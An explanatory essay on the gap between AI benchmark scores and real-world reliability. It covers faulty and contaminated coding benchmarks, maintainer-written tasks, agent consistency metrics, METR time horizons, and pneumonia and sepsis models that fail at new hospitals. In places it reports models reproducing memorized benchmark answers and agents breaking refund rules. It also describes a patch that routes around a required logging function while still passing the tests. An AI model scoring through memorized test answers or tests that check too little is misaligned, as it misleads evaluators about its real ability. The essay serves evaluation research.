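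The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed. The 24 points were measured on models from 2024 and 2025, so they should not be subtracted from a score obtained in late 2026. They do help explain, as METR suggests, why open-source developers in its earlier trial worked more slowly with AI tools whose benchmark scores looked impressive.

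### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A month before METR's study, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It said it did so because some of the tests rejected correct patches and the models had seen some of the answers.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch need not share. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue described. In one case, the original pull request fixed three problems, but the model was told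 about only one.

This seems to conflict with METR's finding that only one of the failed patches for 27 issues was valid. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The two groups also applied different standards. OpenAI's audit counts a working patch that fails an over-strict test as wrongly rejected, but a maintainer might still have refused to merge it.

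Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. The 12 projects are public, and developers train models on public code. To look for memorized answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 recalled the exact fix for a task from a fragment of its description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

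GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer working on the issue at the time could not have known that, because that version did not exist yet.

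The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Strong models can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires, but given OpenAI's findings, memory is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can correct the scores for this effect.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark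 is broken, which could be too low because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. This is possible because some faults make a task easier. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI says such faults arise because programmers wrote the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and because a test meant to confirm one particular change is often unreliable for checking other ways to make it.

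### Benchmarks for mergeable code

After two audits of this kind, the obvious remedy was to have maintainers write the tasks and the marking scheme from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark, built by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They specified "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score for qualities such as readability. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

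Some of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary tests. The grader runs the model's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault. It also checks that the patch doesn't change unrelated files. An AI model judges style and design by comparing the patch with the maintainer's written criteria, which reintroduces some of the subjectivity that automatic tests were supposed to avoid.

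One task asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so no test of current behaviour could have caught the problem. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

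Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full FrontierCode set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. It had scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied. The FrontierCode averages imply that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and a team with mostly easy repairs could expect far better results than 13.4%.

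Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention. Cognition published these scores beside those from the preceding version, 1.1:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
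| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, by 10 points on the older version and by 28 on the newer one. A buyer who saw only the older scores might reasonably have chosen the cheaper model and been surprised by how much correction it needed.

The 45.5% score is not the share of everyday work that the best model in the table can do. Acceptable patches can lose marks for style, so the share of mergeable patches is somewhat higher than the score. The tasks are also harder than average, and Cognition has published no score for human contributors. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so a skilled newcomer would presumably also fall well short of 100% on FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution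 differs from the change that the project merged, which suggests that FrontierCode's standard is stricter than ordinary practice.

Ordinary code review can be quite lax. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed or another performance property, and for most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Maintainers were not detectably more or less likely to merge a fix that came with a test. A merge therefore proves that a maintainer was satisfied, but it doesn't prove that the code works as intended.

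Studies of code after it is merged could provide a better standard, but researchers do not yet agree on how to measure what happens to it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes conflicting findings on how long agents' code lasts to differences in how researchers measured it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differed more from each other than from human programmers. A single maintainability figure for all AI code would hide most of that variation.

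### The dates for contests and for repository work

In contest programming, the date of mastery depends on which competitors the system is compared with. AlphaCode was just short of the average Codeforces entrant in 2022, and OpenAI's system beat the best university team in September 2025. There is no lag to measure after mastery, because the judges' verdict is the only standard and nobody uses the program afterwards.

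There is no secure date for AI mastery of repository work. SWE-bench Verified lacks a human baseline, and its recent scores are contaminated. The closest substitute for a baseline comes from METR's maintainers, who accepted 68% of human patches and an average of about 23% of patches from the five models. Newer models may have reached 68%, but the same reviewers have not assessed them. These tests also provide no date for field evidence, because the maintainers judged patches for old issues in private copies of their projects, and nothing they approved went into use.

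The date for unsupervised use is also unsettled, though people now leave agents alone for much longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from July, Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. Both companies have a commercial interest in that claim. Even if it is true, it only covers supervision while the agent works, and the use is still assisted if an engineer reads the code in the morning before merging it.

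## Repeated runs of AI agents on the same task

In METR's review of AI patches, each model had one attempt at each issue. A single attempt can show that a system is able to do a task, but employers also need to know how consistently it succeeds. Researchers measure this by running an agent several times on the same task. Results often differ between runs, and newer models have improved much less in consistency than in average score.

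### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both score 90% on a benchmark. On pass^5, the share of tasks an agent gets right in all five attempts, A scores about 59% (0.9⁵) and B scores 90%. On pass@5, which requires only one success in five attempts, A scores 99.999% and B still scores 90%.

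The right measure depends on whether anyone can pick out the successful attempt. OpenAI's system solved the hardest problem at the 2025 ICPC finals on its ninth submission, and the judges' computer identified the correct one, so pass@k describes that success well. An airline that gets the same request from nine customers needs a high pass^k, because each customer receives one of the nine outcomes and the airline can't choose the best.

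B is also easier to deploy, because the airline can learn which requests to give to its staff. A could make a mistake on any request, so the staff would have to check them all.

Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a score called outcome consistency. They run each of *T* tasks several times, record the share *p* of runs that succeed on each task, and average over the tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

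The squared term is 1 if every run of a task has the same result and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Agent B scores 1, because its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The score can even fall as an agent improves. For example, an agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0 on that task. The formula also gives somewhat inflated scores when there are few runs. Over five runs per task, agent A would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

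### Four parts of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in the framework. Rabanser and colleagues compared how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control think about reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency covers how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. One measure tracks whether the agent takes the same kinds of action on each run, and a second tracks whether it takes them in the same order. Both matter to anyone who has to audit the work. Another measure tracks how much the cost varies. A data-analysis agent might use 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request, which makes budgeting hard even if both answers are right.

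Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The alterations are faults in the agent's tools, harmless changes in the format of its data, and rewordings of its instructions. If a search service returns an error, for instance, a robust agent tries again or uses another service, while a brittle one may report that there were no results. Because the measure compares two averages, it misses some instability. An agent still scores 1 if a rewording changes which tasks it fails but not how many.

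Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is useful to the person relying on it. Calibration is part of this, but a perfectly calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. For example, a code reviewer that is right 70% of the time and gives every verdict 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which verdicts to check. Suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate but gives 95% confidence to all its correct verdicts and 30% to all its wrong ones. It is less well calibrated, because its 95% verdicts are right 100% of the time and its 30% verdicts are never right, but a user could use those scores to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones without error.

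The framework calls this second ability discrimination and measures it as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score combines the two abilities. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks and here subtracted from 1. The first reviewer scores 0.79 and the second 0.97.

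The framework defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm that does. A language model gives each violation a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts, because good behaviour elsewhere should not offset a rare catastrophe. But the safety score also involves averaging, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%.

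### Fifteen models on GAIA and τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, counting one model twice because it was tested at two settings. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, roughly from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The study used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent serves simulated airline customers, looking up their bookings and issuing refunds or cancellations under the company's rules. The study left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another group had found errors in them.

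Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the names and formats of data, and asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have no such setting and ran with their default settings. In ordinary use, agents often run at a higher temperature, so the study may overstate their consistency.

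Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and offer fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-ended questions, though differences in difficulty could also have contributed.

Calibration improved noticeably and was especially good in the Claude models. Newer models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common remaining violation in all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but an airline that lets an agent issue refunds without review would presumably want a limit on how large a mistake can be, which a low average doesn't provide.

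Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, so pass@k was far higher than pass^k. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. On open-ended work, then, recent models' confidence is about right on average but is a poor guide to which outputs a person should check.

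Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well, though the tests covered only some of the changes an agent would encounter in real use. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models. Oddly, an agent that recovers from a failed database call can have trouble when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A benchmark that words each task only one way can't detect this weakness.

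Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. But the formula also gives a full score for failing every time, so some of a small model's consistency may come from tasks it can't do. The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time, since a newer model may be less consistent on tasks that it sometimes solves and older models never did. That inconsistency would still be a problem for anyone relying on the newer model, but it would not mean the model had become worse at anything.

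The researchers also compared the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with the full set of 50. Accuracy and calibration were both much higher on the sound tasks. Wrong answer keys hurt calibration because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent fails a wrongly graded task on nearly every run, and the formula counts that as consistent.

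### Would better models make the measure redundant?

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways if neither is perfect. An agent that succeeds on every task is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. This weakens the argument that anyone who wants reliability should simply wait for more capable models.

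Accuracy limits how large such differences can be. Agents A and B are the two extremes for a score of 90%, where pass^5 can range from 59% to 90%. The range is 17% to 70% at a score of 70%, but only 95% to 99% at a score of 99%. The objection therefore becomes stronger as scores approach 100%, and a separate test of outcome consistency adds little for an agent at 99%. The calculation applies only to repeated runs of the same tasks under the same conditions. It doesn't cover reworded requests, new data formats, or how much damage the remaining failures do.

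A second objection is that people do not always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency but be useless. The paper's answer is that users can drop or reweight the parts of the framework that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but the overall score then means different things for different jobs.

The study tests its framework on only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of what agents do, and a single task on τ-bench accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. It also used only one scaffold per benchmark (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). Commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex might produce different results, and the authors plan to test them. The study doesn't cover models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. It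 is good evidence that consistency lagged behind accuracy through two years of rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether the lag has continued.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR also uses repeated runs to measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which a curve fitted to the results predicts those success rates. These lengths are the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

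A 50% horizon of two hours could describe an agent with an even chance of success on every two-hour task, or one that always succeeds on half of them and fails on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks was therefore about 33% and its pass@6 about 67%. GPT-5 may still sometimes fail tasks in the first third, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run succeeds in all six more than half the time.

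The table gives horizons at both levels for four models that led METR's measurements at release. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Epoch AI, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's results, as collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The last row shows METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | about 1 hour | about 15 minutes | 4 |
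| o3, April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The figures suggest a lag of roughly a year between sometimes succeeding and usually succeeding. In February 2025, the best model could do one-hour tasks about half the time, and a year later the best model at the time could do them about four times in five. The estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. METR (2026) found that the new set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered those of two older models.

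The 50% horizon in the table grew about fourteenfold and the 80% horizon about fourfold. If this is right, the length of task that the newest models can complete about half the time grew faster than the length they can complete reliably. But part of the difference may come from the curve used to estimate the horizons. METR (2026) notes that this curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at short tasks.

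Estimates for long tasks are also very uncertain. By March 2026, after correcting a statistical mistake, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives a success rate of 98% on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. That is high enough for most assisted use but would still mean 20 failures per 1,000 short jobs.

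ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's time horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would shift the 50% and 80% horizons together, leaving their ratio about the same.

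The ratio has a different problem, which is that three of the four 80% horizons in the table are less exact than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. An agent's success rate is therefore nearly the same across that range, and a small change in it can move the 80% horizon by many minutes. The three horizons fall within this range.

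METR's latest results, from November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, and most of the human times behind it are estimates. If the 80% horizon were still a fourteenth as long as the 50% horizon, it would be about three hours.

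Results on open-ended tasks were weaker. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This resembles the contrast between τ-bench and GAIA, although METR measured the quality of the work rather than its consistency.

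Companies' own records suggest that horizons are even shorter on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

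Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By Naam's estimate, METR's chart would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. These multiples are rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on a general index of capability. Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If 15% were, no agent could succeed on more than 85%, and even a very good one would have a short 80% horizon. The direction of the difference is easier to believe than its size, since METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and staff at a company often have neither.

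### Measuring how often models guess

An agent that recognises when it is likely to fail can stop and ask for help. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a simple form of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. The firm takes the questions a model did not get right and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, which the firm calls the hallucination rate.

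An accuracy score does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first has a hallucination rate of 60%, it answers 240 of the remaining 400 questions wrongly and declines the rest, so 29% of the answers its user receives are false. If the second has a rate of 5%, it gives only 20 wrong answers, and about 3% of the answers its user receives are false.

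A model with a low guessing rate is not necessarily safer, because the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives 60 wrong answers. A model that answers only 400 correctly and guesses wrong on 15% of the rest gives 90 wrong answers and leaves 510 questions unanswered.

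## Medical imaging systems tested at new hospitals

A medical imaging system has to work in hospitals that differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping, but developers often test it only on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When researchers in 2018 tested pneumonia models on X-rays from other hospitals, the models did worse, partly because they had learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease.

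### CheXNet and its four radiologists

In November 2017 a team at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a neural network that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The team trained it on 98,637 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017). Software had labelled the X-rays by searching the accompanying radiology reports for 14 diseases.

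Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience independently labelled the test set of 420 other X-rays from the same collection. The team had no laboratory results or later diagnoses to confirm which patients had pneumonia, so it scored CheXNet on its agreement with each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist on agreement with the other three and CheXNet.

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the first reader's flagged images that the second also flagged) and recall (the share of the second reader's flagged images that the first also flagged). If two readers each flag 50 images and agree on 20, precision and recall are both 40% and F1 is 0.40. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the true lead could have been very small. One of the radiologists scored 0.442,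 higher than CheXNet's average.

"Better than radiologists" meant that CheXNet agreed with individual radiologists somewhat more than a typical radiologist agreed with the other readers. Because the radiologists agreed so little with one another, the test could not establish who was right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet as more accurate than a panel of radiologists, but the four radiologists in the test worked separately.

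The radiologists also had less information than they would at work. They saw only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and they did not have the patient's history. CheXNet worked under the same restrictions, so the comparison was fair, but the mastery date for pneumonia, late 2017, is still based on a weak human baseline.

### How a rare disease produces false alarms

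Doctors usually describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose a hospital uses a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have pneumonia. The system flags 90 of the 100 people with pneumonia, but also 990 of the 9,900 without it, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are correct. If 30% of the patients had pneumonia, the same system would raise 2,700 correct alarms and 700 false ones, and 79% would be correct.

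A system can therefore become much less useful in a new hospital even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the system will then miss more ill patients. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

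### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it with 158,323 X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model at NIH, one at Mount Sinai and one on both collections. Each model then read X-rays of new patients from its own hospitals and X-rays from places it had never seen. The AUCs were:

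| Trained at | Same hospitals, new patients | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five scores from other hospitals are lower, and three of the drops are statistically significant. The other two involve Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

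The combined model reached an AUC of 0.931 on the mixture of X-rays from both hospitals. When Zech and colleagues scored it on each hospital's X-rays separately, it got only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. It did better on the mixture because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was enough to make a good guess without looking at the lungs. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

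A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays correctly. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough by themselves. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from those of inpatient wards every time. The two departments used different manufacturers' scanners, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards.

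To test whether the pneumonia models used such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so testing only at the original hospitals would have favored the model that did worse in Indiana.

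Some of the drop between hospitals may have come from differences in labelling. Mount Sinai's labelling counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A model trained on one definition of pneumonia will score lower under another even if it reads the images equally well.

The study reset the alarm threshold for every test set so that the model caught about 95% of cases. This favoured the models, because a hospital that buys a finished product may not have enough labelled images to do the same. Even so, nearly all alarms were false where pneumonia was rare. Of the patients flagged by the Mount Sinai model, 48% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only 1.4% did at NIH. The model's specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%, but the rarity of pneumonia at NIH explains most of the difference. Even if specificity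 had stayed at 43%, only about 2% of the alarms at NIH would have been real.

### How common the drop is

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 also had high accuracy on X-rays from sources they had seen in training and poor accuracy on others. It attributed the difference to features such as the X-ray machine or how patients stood in it. Performance can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model scored an AUC of 0.76 on its original patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

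Mousa reports that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. This is the upper end of what researchers have found, so a buyer can't predict a system's performance at their own hospital by subtracting 20 points from the vendor's score. The largest drop in Zech and colleagues' table is about 12 points, and the smallest is under 3.

Many developers do not collect the evidence that would narrow this range. According to Mousa, 38% of the 2024 US radiology models whose developers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. There is little reason to expect that models whose developers did not report a number were tested more widely.

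Test collections also tend to be easier than everyday clinical cases. Their makers often include only images whose diagnosis several experts agree on, and discard those that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. Mousa describes a pneumonia model that had trouble with mild cases and with lung conditions that look like pneumonia. A radiologist told her about another model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks the staples leave on a scan.

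External validation does not catch every shortcut. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and that it might score well at every hospital because such tubes are used everywhere. It would then fail in the emergency department, where patients arrive without one.

### Eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alerts in Michigan

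The two best-known field tests from this period were of systems outside radiology. Google had developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues reported that it matched eye specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of nurses using the system at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

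The nurses often had to take photographs in rooms they could not darken, so patients' pupils stayed small. People could still get some information from many of the photographs that the system rejected. Patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to a specialist at another hospital, and slow internet connections kept other patients waiting for results. These problems had not affected the system's score on stored photographs, because those had already been taken and selected.

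Later results from Thailand were much better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the system gave its result during the visit and a retina specialist then checked the images. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91%, compared with 85% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. This is field evidence that the system can read usable photographs at least as well as specialists. The programme still referred nearly a third of the patients to an eye doctor, some because their images were ungradable or their eyesight was poor.

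Epic's sepsis model, which missed 67% of cases according to Mondal and Bhardwaj, uses health records instead of images. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays despite missing so many cases. Only 12% of those alarms were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

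In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. The new version also stopped using antibiotic orders as a predictor. These orders predict sepsis well, but mainly because a doctor already suspects it, and an alarm at that point adds little. Local training addresses the differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. Good results at one hospital are then weaker evidence that the model will work at another, so each hospital has to validate its own version.

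### IDx-DR and the option to refuse

The makers of IDx-DR, another system for diabetic retinopathy, dealt with unfamiliar conditions by excluding them. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed clinics to use it without a doctor reading the images. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the photographs must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the image, the software must withhold a result and refer the patient to an eye care professional.

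The FDA requires makers of assistive tools to show only that their tools match products already on the market. Makers of autonomous tools must also show that their software will reject scans that it can't read reliably.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in ten primary care practices, where existing staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. The system achieved 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the investigators had set beforehand. It gave a result for 96% of patients. Staff could widen a patient's pupils with eye drops when the first pictures were inadequate, which probably explains much of the difference from the Thai clinics.

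Retinopathy screening has an unusually clear date for its field evidence because IDx-DR was tested in ordinary practices against a standard set in advance. That evidence came in 2018, about two years after Google's system matched specialists on stored photographs, and IDx-DR was authorized for unsupervised use the same year. The lag was short because the task was narrow. IDx-DR makes a single judgment about one disease, whereas a radiologist reading an abdominal scan has to look for everything. When IDx-DR gives no result, the patient faces little more than the referral they would have needed anyway.

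Rejecting images causes little trouble only if it is rare. At a rejection rate of 4%, a clinic that screens 1,000 people sends 40 of them to a specialist because they have no result. If the rate among patients were 21%, as it was among the Thai images, the clinic would send 210, and in a region with few specialists they might wait months.

### General-purpose models on radiology exams

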